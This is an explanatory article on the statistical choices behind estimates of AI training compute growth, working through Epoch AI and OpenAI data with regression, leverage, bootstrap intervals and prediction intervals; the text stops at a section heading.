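# Statistical choices and uncertainty in estimates of AI training compute growth

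## Training compute, growth factors and doubling times

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown by many factors of ten since about 2010, but estimates of its growth rate differ widely. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2021 critique on the Alignment Forum, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the three years after OpenAI's report. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four to five times per year.

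Over three years, a doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 1,500. Epoch's rate multiplies it by 64 to 125, and the critique's count by less than two. Much of this spread comes from analysts' choices about which models to count, which dates to cover, whether to keep a few extreme models, and what type of curve to fit. Disagreement over how much compute a particular model used accounts for less of it.

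### What the figure counts

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. OpenAI's 2018 post used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP for the Transformer, the 2017 network design from which today's language models descend. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly seventy million times the Transformer's figure.

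By convention, training compute means the number of operations in a model's final training run, excluding failed attempts and smaller trial runs. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) uses this definition because papers seldom report the compute used before the final run, so a wider definition could be applied to only a few models. OpenAI also counted compute per model because it wanted the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. It rejected the capacity of the biggest data centre as a measure because limits on running chips in parallel had restricted how much of that capacity a single model could use.

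Lawmakers define training compute more broadly. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further to adapt it. California's 2025 law on frontier models also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Epoch's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so the same model can have two correct figures. The growth rate is the same under both definitions if the extra compute stays a constant share of the total. If that share rises from year to year, compute grows faster under the broader definition.

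### How researchers estimate it

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. For other models, researchers usually estimate it with one of two methods that OpenAI described in 2018 and Epoch later adopted.

Counting operations starts from the design of the network. Each connection costs two operations per input, a multiplication and an addition. Training sends every example forward through the network and then backward, to calculate how the connections should change, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The forward cost therefore enters three times:

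training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes over the data

Epoch's researchers calculate that the Transformer uses 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word) in one forward pass. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Multiplying these numbers together and then by the factor of three gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's figure was 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, about 10% higher.

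The other method needs no knowledge of the network and starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice; delays in memory and in the network between chips keep it well below one. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Assuming a utilisation of 0.3, Epoch's researchers estimate that this training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

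That 0.3 utilisation rate is a judgement, and analysts have used different values. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics chips in 2018, while Epoch's researchers often assumed 10% for their 2022 dataset. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else, though they were unsure which rate was best. Moving from 10% to 30% triples a model's compute estimate, but making the same change for every model leaves the growth rate unchanged because all the estimates rise by the same factor. An error affects the growth rate only if it changes over time or differs between small and large models.

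When a paper gives enough detail to use both methods, their results can be compared. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of OpenAI's series, OpenAI calculated 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from the paper's report of two GPUs running for five to six days, and 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by counting operations. The two methods do not always agree so closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. For recent models whose developers disclose neither design nor hardware, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. The possible error in these estimates is larger.

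### One growth rate in three units

If training compute multiplies by the same number every year, that number is the growth factor, g. A growth factor of four, written 4x/year, means that compute quadruples each year, a rise of 300%. If compute starts at C, it is C × g^t after t years.

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Growth in OOMs per year is the base-10 logarithm of g, so 10x/year is one OOM per year and 4x/year is about 0.6.

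The doubling time is the number of months that compute takes to double at a constant growth factor. To find it, set g^t equal to 2 and solve for t, which gives ln 2 / ln g in years. In months:

doubling time = 12 ln 2 / ln g

The table applies these conversions to five growth factors, each of which is equal or close to a published estimate.

| Growth factor | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) | Time to grow tenfold (months) | Growth over five years |
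|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x/year | 0.36 | 10.0 | 33 | 64-fold |
| 3.3x/year | 0.52 | 7.0 | 23 | 391-fold |
| 4x/year | 0.60 | 6.0 | 20 | 1,024-fold |
| 5x/year | 0.70 | 5.2 | 17 | 3,125-fold |
| 10x/year | 1.00 | 3.6 | 12 | 100,000-fold |

Publications use these units interchangeably. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard lists the growth of frontier language models as 5x/year, a doubling time of 5.2 months, and 0.7 OOMs per year, which all describe the same growth rate.

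Whether growth is expressed as an annual factor or a doubling time affects how large a disagreement looks. Doubling times of 6.0 and 5.2 months differ by only three and a half weeks, but they correspond to growth of 4x and 5x/year. Over five years, those rates multiply compute by 1,024 and 3,125, so a forecaster who picks the higher rate projects about three times as much compute. Equal steps in the growth factor also produce unequal changes in doubling time. Going from 2.3x to 3.3x/year shortens the doubling time by three months, whereas going from 4x to 5x/year shortens it by less than one.

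Growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year are easier to project with because differences between them add up over time. The gap between 4x and 5x per year is about 0.1 OOM per year, which grows to about half an OOM, or a factor of three, after five years.

Rounding can cause similar errors. OpenAI described its 2018 trend both as a doubling every 3.4 months and as roughly a factor of ten each year. A 3.4-month doubling time corresponds to 11.5x/year. The difference is small enough for a summary of past data, but over five years a 3.4-month doubling time gives about 205,000-fold growth, twice what 10x/year gives.

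### Why forecasters and regulators use the growth rate

Training compute is useful to forecasters because they can measure it, at least roughly, and because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Better algorithms and data matter too, but they are harder to measure. Epoch recommended its estimate of 4 to 5x/year as a baseline for future growth, which forecasters would then adjust for any bottlenecks or accelerations they expect.

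Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extends the trend over 70 years. In its simulations, training compute keeps doubling about every six months for another 8 to 18 years, then slows to the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips. The paper compares this projection with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain, to estimate how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system. Leaving aside progress in algorithms, the projection passes Cotra's median requirement around August 2046. Any error in the growth rate carries over into the forecast and compounds for as long as the fast trend is assumed to last.

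The same high growth rate can be used to support opposite conclusions about AI progress. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, cited the 2018 trend in arguing that artificial general intelligence might plausibly arrive soon. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. One argument for that view is that a steeper trend reaches budget limits sooner. In 2018 OpenAI valued the hardware behind the largest training runs at single-digit millions of dollars, and put the world's total hardware budget at a trillion dollars a year. Spending that started at $5 million and grew tenfold each year would reach a trillion dollars in a little over five years, compared with nearly nine years at 4x/year. Cheaper chips would lengthen both periods, but the steeper trend would still reach the limit first.

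The growth rate matters to regulators because some laws set fixed compute thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. California's law starts at 10^26 FLOP. A leading developer would take 20 months to go from the EU threshold to the California one if its training compute grew 4x/year, and 33 months if it grew 2.3x/year.

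After the largest models pass a compute threshold, others follow, so a rule written for a handful of models comes to cover many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's projections also show the number of notable models above any given threshold rising faster and faster. The AI Act partly allows for this by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. How often that will be necessary depends in part on how fast training compute grows.

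### Epoch's database and its terms

Many of the estimates published since 2022 use Epoch's database of AI models. The database began with a little over 120 models gathered for Epoch's 2022 paper and had grown to 3,545 by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page. Any given growth estimate leaves out most of these entries. For its 2024 analysis, Epoch had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024.

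A notable model is one that meets Epoch's criteria for citations, benchmark results, historical importance or use. A frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. A record-setting model is one that used more training compute than any earlier model.

Growth estimates usually come with a 90% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value about nine times in ten if repeated many times on fresh data of the same kind. This depends on the method's assumptions, so the interval accounts for chance variation in which models appear in the data, but not for a badly chosen sample or the wrong type of curve. For example, Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x/year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x/year. Over five years, those bounds imply 1,024-fold and 7,776-fold growth.

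## Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute

Most published growth rates come from log-linear regression. Analysts plot each model's training compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date, find the straight line closest to the points, and convert its slope into a growth factor. Epoch AI reports the slope of such a line for every trend in its 2024 analysis.

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The logarithm also keeps the largest models from dominating the fit. Grok 4 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the combined compute of the four models in the example below, so a curve through the raw FLOP figures would fit Grok 4 closely and barely depend on GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same whether the model used 10^18 FLOP or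 10^26.

### The slope and its standard error

The equation of the line is:

log10 C = a + b t + error

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, a is the height of the line at t = 0, and b is the slope in OOMs per year. The growth factor is 10^b. The error is the model's vertical distance from the line, so an error of +0.3 means the model used twice as much compute as the line gives for its date.

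Least squares, the usual way to choose a and b, minimises the sum of the squared errors. Writing y for log10 C, that sum is:

S = Σ (y − a − b t)²

At the minimum, the derivative of S with respect to a is zero, which gives a = ȳ − b t̄, where ȳ and t̄ are the averages of y and t. The line therefore passes through the point of average date and average log compute. Substituting this value of a into S and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the slope:

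b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

The slope would come out differently with a different draw of models, and its standard error measures by how much. The formula for b is a weighted sum of the y values, in which each model's weight is (t − t̄) / Σ (t − t̄)². If the errors are independent and all have variance σ², the variance of b is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to σ² / Σ (t − t̄)². Analysts do not know σ, so they estimate it from the residuals, the distances between the points and the fitted line:

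s² = Σ residual² / (n − 2)

standard error of b = s / √Σ (t − t̄)²

The divisor is n − 2 because the line has two free parameters. With only two models, the line would pass through both, so both residuals would be zero. The standard error shrinks when the points lie closer to the line, when there are more of them, and when their dates span a longer period.

These formulas rest on three assumptions. One is constant growth, which means that the true trend is straight and models scatter evenly above and below it at every date. If growth slowed halfway through the period, the calculation would still give a single slope, which might match neither half, and a line that changes slope would fit better.

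The standard error formula assumes that the models' distances from the line are independent, meaning that one model's distance does not help predict another's. Successive models from the same developer, or models that depend on the same generation of chips, can sit above or below the line together. Counting them as independent overstates the evidence, so the standard error is usually too small.

Equal scatter means that models spread around the line by the same amount at every date. This is doubtful in Epoch AI's 2022 data, because a group of very large models began to appear in late 2015, two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend. Unequal scatter makes the standard error unreliable but does not bias the slope.

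### A worked example with four models

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives training compute of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (released 28 May 2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (14 March 2023) and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (6 December 2023). Epoch AI puts Grok 4 (9 July 2025) at about 5 × 10^26. The table measures time in years from the release of GPT-3. The average date is 2.855 and the average log compute is 25.295.

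| Model | t | y | t − t̄ | y − ȳ | (t − t̄)² | (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 23.48 | −2.855 | −1.815 | 8.151 | 5.182 |
| GPT-4 | 2.79 | 25.30 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Gemini Ultra | 3.52 | 25.70 | 0.665 | 0.405 | 0.442 | 0.269 |
| Grok 4 | 5.11 | 26.70 | 2.255 | 1.405 | 5.085 | 3.168 |
| Sum | | | | | 13.68 | 8.62 |

The slope is 8.62 / 13.68 = 0.63 OOMs per year. The growth factor is 10^0.63, or 4.3x/year, and the doubling time is 5.7 months. Counting time in whole calendar months instead of days lowers the slope slightly, to 0.62 OOMs per year, or 4.2x/year.

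The four points lie close to the line. The largest residual, GPT-4's, is about 0.05 OOMs, or 12%. The standard error of the slope is about 0.01, and with only two degrees of freedom a 90% interval extends 2.92 standard errors either way, from 4.0x to 4.6x per year.

This interval reflects only how closely the four compute estimates fit a straight line, and the estimates themselves could be wrong. Epoch AI says its FLOP estimate for Grok 4 relies largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague, and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up training from Grok 3. If the true figure were half as large, 2.5 × 10^26, Grok 4's y value would fall to 26.40 and the average to 25.22, which would reduce the sum in the last column to 7.94. The slope would then be 7.94 / 13.68 = 0.58 OOMs per year, which is 3.8x/year and a doubling time of 6.2 months. This growth rate is outside the 90% interval.

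Four hand-picked models illustrate the arithmetic but don't provide an estimate of how fast compute grew, because the result depends on which model comes last. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, both from February 2025. Ending the series with Grok 3 instead of Grok 4 raises growth to 4.6x/year, and ending it with GPT-4.5 lowers it to 3.3x/year. Epoch had the same problem in 2024 when it fitted a line to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone and got 10.9x/year, with a 90% interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. It considered this result too noisy and preferred the 5.3x/year it found for a wider set of OpenAI's top models.

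### Leverage

Halving the estimate for GPT-4 instead of Grok 4 would have barely changed the slope. Each model's weight in the slope formula is proportional to its distance from the average date, and GPT-4 came out within a month of that date. Changing the estimate for a model in the middle of the period can raise or lower the whole line but hardly tilts it, while changing one near either end tilts it more.

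Statisticians measure this with leverage, which depends only on the dates:

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ (t − t̄)²

A leverage of 0.85 means that if a model's log compute rises by 1, the fitted line at that model's date rises by 0.85. For a straight line, the leverages always add up to two. The table shows the leverage of each model in the example, and the growth factor after halving only that model's compute estimate.

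| Model | Leverage | Slope after halving (OOMs/year) | Growth factor after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 4.9x/year |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 4.3x/year |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.28 | 0.62 | 4.1x/year |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 3.8x/year |

Halving the compute estimate for an early model steepens the fitted line, while halving it for a late model flattens the line. The same factor-of-two error can therefore give an estimated growth rate anywhere from 3.8x to 4.9x per year, depending on which model it affects.

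The effect is smaller in larger samples. If 98 models were spread evenly over twelve years, roughly the size and span of Epoch's 2022 sample, halving the compute estimate for the last one would lower the slope by only about 0.0015 OOMs per year, which changes the growth factor by less than half a percent. Leverage remains a problem when several models near one end share an error, or when one of them is off by a factor of a hundred. The newest models have high leverage, and they are often the ones whose developers disclose least.

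### Growth between two endpoints

The simplest growth rate needs no regression. Divide the compute of the last model by that of the first, and take the root for the number of years between them:

endpoint growth factor = (C_last / C_first)^(1/T)

Calculating growth from GPT-3 and Grok 4 alone gives 4.3x/year, the same as the fitted line, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra happen to lie close to the line joining those two models. The estimates vary more over shorter gaps, with 4.5x/year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 3.5x/year from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra, and 4.3x/year from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4.

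An endpoint rate uses only the first and last models, so the models in between don't reduce its error. Under the assumptions of the previous formulas, its standard error is √2 σ / T. For 98 evenly spaced models, that is about four times the standard error of the fitted slope.

A growth estimate based on two endpoints can be unstable even when each endpoint summarises many models. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the median training compute of notable models was 6.33 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, 3.03 × 10^24 in 2024 and 4.08 × 10^24 in 2025. The median grew 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, a doubling time of about two months, and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025, a doubling time of about 28 months. The paper attributes the earlier jump to the arrival and rapid evolution of large language models, and uses 1.35x/year when it compares its result with other estimates. Growth over the two years together averages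 8x/year. A trend estimate should not depend this heavily on one year's median, so 1.35x/year is hard to defend as a measure of the trend.

The Alignment Forum critique of OpenAI's trend also rests on endpoints. According to Epoch AI's 2022 paper, the critique's author found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. This comparison is a sound measure of how much the largest run grew between those years, but a weak basis for a growth rate because it depends heavily on how unusual AlphaGo Zero was for its time.

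### What the line describes

A fitted line follows the average log compute of the sampled models at each date. Averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking a geometric mean. For two models that used 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 10^24 FLOP, while the ordinary average is about 5 × 10^24. If models scatter symmetrically around the line on the log scale, the line gives the median compute at each date.

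The largest training run can be far above the fitted line. In Epoch's 2022 paper, the line for all 98 models from 2010 to 2022 ended at 6 × 10^22 FLOP in early 2022. GPT-3 had used five times as much compute nearly two years earlier.

The average and the largest training run grow at the same rate only if the ratio between them stays constant. Epoch estimated in 2024 that training compute grew 4.1x per year for notable models and 5.3x per year for frontier models between 2010 and May 2024. At those rates, the ratio between the two trend lines would have grown about fortyfold over the period.

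A line fitted to frontier models describes their average growth, which can differ from the growth of the largest run. The 5x/year on Epoch AI's dashboard is the trend among the five largest language models. If the largest run had grown at that rate since GPT-3, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2025, twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The 5x/year trend and the Grok 4 estimate are compatible if the rest of the top five were further behind GPT-3 in 2020 than the rest of the top five were behind Grok 4 in 2025.

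The sample affects the slope only when its composition changes over time. Epoch's 2022 paper notes that adding less-cited models, which tend to use less compute, would lower the whole line without changing its slope if they were spread evenly across the years. Adding them mostly in recent years would make the line flatter.

A more recent Epoch AI analysis shows how much the sample of models can affect a slope. The hardware method multiplies chip speed, number of chips and training time, so the slopes of their logarithms should roughly add up to the slope for training compute if every line covers the same models. Epoch found that chip speed grew 1.41x per year, chip quantity 1.69x and training time 1.53x, which multiply to about 3.6x. Yet training compute itself grew 4.17x per year, and for models with all three figures available the product grew 4.27x. Epoch attributes the shortfall to missing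 data. It knows different quantities for different models, so each slope describes a slightly different sample.

### Quantile regression

Analysts who care about the upper edge of the distribution can fit a line to it directly. Quantile regression replaces the squared errors of least squares with a penalty that treats points above and below the line differently. For the 90th percentile, a model one order of magnitude above the line costs 0.9 and a model one order of magnitude below it costs 0.1. In general, for a chosen quantile τ:

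penalty = τ × distance, for a model above the line

penalty = (1 − τ) × distance, for a model below the line

Raising the line slightly reduces the penalty for every model above it and increases the penalty for every model below it. The total penalty is lowest when these effects balance, which happens when a fraction τ of the models lie below the line. With τ = 0.5 the line follows the median model, and with τ = 0.9 its slope estimates how fast the 90th-percentile model's compute grows.

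Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, applied the method to a related problem. Using thousands of models, they estimated the 98th percentile of benchmark scores for a given amount of training compute. They used a high quantile rather than the best observed score because outliers were common in every family of models. To test the curve, they measured the share of scores from later releases that fell below it. On four of six benchmarks, this share was within two percentage points of the 98% target.

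A quantile line handles models with extreme compute better than a least-squares line does. Once a model lies above the quantile line, moving it further up does not change the fit, so a run a thousand times above trend affects the fit no more than one ten times above. Fitting a line to record-setting models does not limit the influence of outliers in this way, and Epoch's 2022 paper warns that outliers are likely to dominate such trends.

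The disadvantage of fitting a line to a high quantile is that few models determine it. Among the 333 compute estimates in Epoch's 2024 analysis, only about seven would lie above a 98th-percentile line, and about 33 above a 90th-percentile line. The line also depends on how many small models the database contains. If recent years include more of them, the 90th-percentile model of those years is smaller and the line flattens. Epoch's top-ten definition of the frontier avoids this because small models never enter the sample, so it is safer for a database whose coverage changes from year to year.

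### R-squared

Reports of a fitted line often include R-squared, the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ residual² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

An R² of one means that every point lies on the line, and zero means that the line fits no better than a flat one at the average. In the four-model example, R² is 0.999. Halving the estimate for Grok 4 lowers R² only to 0.99, even though the growth factor drops from 4.3x to 3.8x per year.

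R² can rise simply because the window is longer. A longer window contains more growth, so log compute varies more in total, while the scatter around the line may stay the same. In Epoch's 2022 paper, the line through all models from 2010 to 2022 has an R² of 0.70 and a doubling time of 5.6 months. Starting in 2012 cuts R² to 0.58 but leaves the doubling time almost unchanged, at 5.7 months. A low R² is no reason to discard a slope, since it may only mean that developers were training models of very different sizes at the same time.

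A high R² does not show that growth was constant. Suppose that compute grows 10x/year for five years and then 2.5x/year for another five, with no scatter. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute over those ten years has a slope of 5x/year, a rate that never applied in any year, and an R² of 0.96. R² is high because the steady rise over ten years accounts for most of the variation, and the bend in the middle adds only small residuals. A plot would show a pattern in those residuals that R² does not capture, with the line above the points at both ends and below them in the middle.

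The trend with the highest R² in Epoch's 2022 paper soon ended. A line fitted to seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017 had an R² of 0.95 and a doubling time of 3.0 months. For the fifteen large-scale models from then until February 2022, the doubling time was 8.7 months. Extending the earlier line over those fifty months would have predicted roughly 100,000-fold growth, while the line fitted to the later models rose about 50-fold.

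## Bootstrap confidence intervals and what they leave out

The formula for a slope's standard error assumes that models scatter equally around the line at every date, which is doubtful for training compute. Epoch AI instead computes its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which refits the line to many random samples of the same data. This removes the need for equal scatter, but the intervals still depend on choosing the right type of curve and on the models being independent.

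### How the bootstrap works

To find out how much a slope depends on which models happen to be in the sample, an analyst would ideally collect many separate samples and fit a line to each. Only one history of AI exists to sample from. The bootstrap treats the models already collected as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new samples from them, as explained by Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. For a growth rate, it has four steps:

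1. From the n models in the data, draw n at random with replacement, keeping each model's date and compute together. Some models come up more than once, and on average about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Fit a line to the models in this draw and record its slope.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 slopes and read off the quantiles. For a 90% interval these are the 5th and 95th percentiles, roughly the 50th and 950th slopes in the list. Convert both to growth factors.

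The earlier example with GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 is small enough to list every possible draw. Four models give 4^4 = 256 ordered draws. Four of these contain only one model and have no slope, leaving 252. Fourteen draws contain only GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which came out nine months apart, and they give the lowest growth rate, 3.5x/year. Another fourteen contain only GPT-3 and GPT-4 and give the highest, 4.5x/year. Each group makes up 5.6% of the usable draws, so the 5th percentile falls in the lowest group and the 95th in the highest. The 90% bootstrap interval is therefore 3.5x to 4.5x/year, while the formula gave 4.0x to 4.6x. Both ends of the bootstrap interval come from draws with only two different models, which is a good reason not to trust it.

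Hesterberg warns that simple percentile bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow for small samples, even though people often think of the bootstrap as a small-sample method. For a mean, an interval that should miss the true value 5% of the time misses it almost 10% of the time with ten observations and 5.6% of the time with 80. Some published growth rates are based on very few models. Epoch's 2022 interval for the compute doubling time of large-scale models, 2.1 to 3.5 months, is based on seven models and is probably too narrow for this reason alone.

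More resamples do not make up for a small sample, because every draw comes from the same few models. They only reduce the randomness of the resampling. Hesterberg considers 1,000 adequate for a rough interval and recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy matters, since the ends of the interval depend on a small share of the draws. Epoch normally uses 1,000. Its 2024 appendix gives the top-ten growth rate in two tables, apparently for the same fit, and the intervals differ by a harmless amount (4.86x to 5.69x in one, 4.83x to 5.67x in the other).

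The bootstrap also works for quantities that have no convenient formula. Epoch uses the same resamples to put intervals around BIC scores and the dates at which growth changed.

### Adding random error to the compute figures

For its 2022 paper, Epoch AI added a step to the procedure, multiplying each model's compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for errors. It chose this range because the operation-counting and hardware methods had differed by about a factor of two when applied to the same model.

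The random number has a log-uniform distribution, so its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere between log(1/2) and log(2). A factor of one half is then as likely as a factor of two, and the errors do not shift the line up or down on average.

This extra step hardly changes the interval. The log-uniform factor has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOMs, while frontier models in Epoch's 2024 analysis have a standard deviation of about 0.73 OOMs around their trend line. The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.73² + 0.17²) = 0.75 OOMs, and the interval widens by about 3%. The interval for notable models, which scatter more, would widen even less.

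The added noise is unnecessary in one respect, because it counts the researchers' errors twice. The recorded compute figures already contain those errors, and ordinary resampling picks them up as part of the scatter. Neither version of the bootstrap captures an error that many models share. If researchers assumed too high a utilisation rate for every recent model, all the late points would be too high and the line would be too steep. Separate random factors for each model cannot reproduce this, however large the typical error is, because they mostly cancel out.

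### Why intervals for doubling times are lopsided

The 2022 paper reports doubling times, which in months equal 3.61 divided by the slope in OOMs per year. This division stretches the interval on the slow-growth side, because the doubling time rises faster as the slope approaches zero, as the table shows.

| Slope (OOMs/year) | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3x/year | 4.5 |
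| 0.6 | 4.0x/year | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5x/year | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6x/year | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1.3x/year | 36 |
| 0.05 | 1.1x/year | 72 |
| 0 | 1x/year | none |
| −0.1 | 0.8x/year | −36 |

For sixteen large-scale models released from September 2015 onwards, Epoch estimates that training compute grew by 0.4 OOMs per year, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.5. The corresponding doubling time has a median of 10.1 months and an interval from 7.7 to 17.1 months, which extends 2.4 months below the median and 7 months above it.

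A doubling time is not meaningful if the slope might be zero. Epoch's 2022 paper estimates a doubling time of 4.5 months for thirteen game-playing systems, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. The lower bound means that compute halves every 4.1 months, a slope of −0.88 OOMs per year, and the upper bound corresponds to a slope of +0.10.

This interval does not cover the range between those two slopes, because sorting the resamples by doubling time does not sort them by slope. Slightly falling trends come first, because their doubling times are large negative numbers, followed by steeply falling trends, then the fastest-growing trends, with doubling times of a month or two, and finally slightly rising trends. A slight decline and a slight rise are almost the same result, but they are at opposite ends of the list, and the interval cuts off both. Taken literally, −4.1 to 35.5 months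 includes all growth faster than 1.3x/year and any decline steeper than a halving every 4.1 months, but excludes constant compute.

The lower limit is negative partly by chance. It is roughly the 25th of 1,000 resampled doubling times, sorted from lowest to highest, and a resample with a falling trend gives a negative doubling time. If slightly fewer resamples had produced a falling trend, the lower limit would have been a short positive doubling time, and the interval would have looked like evidence of fast growth.

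The same fit is easy to interpret as a slope, which has a median of 0.8 OOMs per year and an interval from 0.0 to 1.1, or from no growth to about 13x/year. Thirteen systems are therefore too few to show whether compute for game-playing AI grew at all. Epoch reported that it could not find a consistent trend in games. Its possible explanations included sparse data and that each game may have its own scaling behaviour. Analysts can avoid the problem with doubling times by computing the interval for the slope, converting it at the end, and giving no upper limit for the doubling time if the slope's interval reaches zero.

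Intervals for growth factors are also lopsided, but they stay finite. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch found growth of 4.4x/year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. The upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one, but in orders of magnitude per year the estimate is 0.64 and the interval runs from 0.18 to 1.07, which is nearly symmetrical.

### The slope and the next model

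Epoch's confidence interval for growth in frontier models' training compute from 2010 to May 2024 is 4.9x to 5.7x per year. This interval is for the slope of the trend line, not the range in which the next model should fall, and individual models can be far from the line.

A prediction interval covers a new model, so it also has to include the scatter of models around the line. Let s be the standard deviation of the residuals and h the leverage formula from the previous section, calculated for the date in question. Then:

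standard error of the line at that date = s √h

standard error for a new model at that date = s √(1 + h)

As the sample grows, h and the uncertainty about the line both shrink towards zero, but the uncertainty about a new model never falls below s.

Epoch's 2024 appendix gives enough information for a rough prediction interval. Epoch fitted the line to nine-tenths of the frontier models, measured how far the remaining tenth lay from it, and repeated this for each tenth. The mean squared error was 0.53. If the unit is squared OOMs, which fits the width of Epoch's slope interval, the typical error is √0.53 = 0.73 OOMs. A 90% prediction interval would extend 1.645 times that distance on either side of the line, which is 1.2 OOMs, or a factor of 16. For notable models the mean squared error was 3.27, and the same calculation gives a factor of more than 900.

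The uncertainty in the slope is small by comparison. Projections at 4.9x and 5.7x/year differ by 16% after one year and by a factor of about two after five. The factor of 16 is approximate, because it assumes normally distributed errors, and models must pass a minimum size to enter the top ten. It also comes from models released within the period, so it does not account for later changes in the trend.

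Confidence bands on charts can be confusing. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) plots the cost of training hardware for frontier models with a shaded band around the trend, labelled as the 90% confidence interval of the mean. Such a band gets narrower as the data grow, and it will miss many individual models even if the fit is perfect.

The same paper projects that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The projection starts from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and applies growth of 2.4x/year. The 90% interval for that growth rate is 2.0x to 2.9x, which alone gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion. That range does not account for the possibility that GPT-4 was unusually expensive or cheap for its date.

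In a separate analysis of training time, Epoch AI carried slope uncertainty into a forecast. Using 38 frontier language models, it found that training runs have lengthened by 1.4x/year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 1.5x. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because better chips and algorithms would arrive during the run. To forecast when the trend would reach this limit, Epoch repeatedly drew a growth rate from one set of bootstrap results and a limit from another, then calculated the date on which the trend would reach the limit. The median was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Most of the width of this interval comes from uncertainty in the limit, which has its own interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The forecast applies to the trend line, so a single long run could reach the limit much earlier.

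### The specification stays the same in every resample

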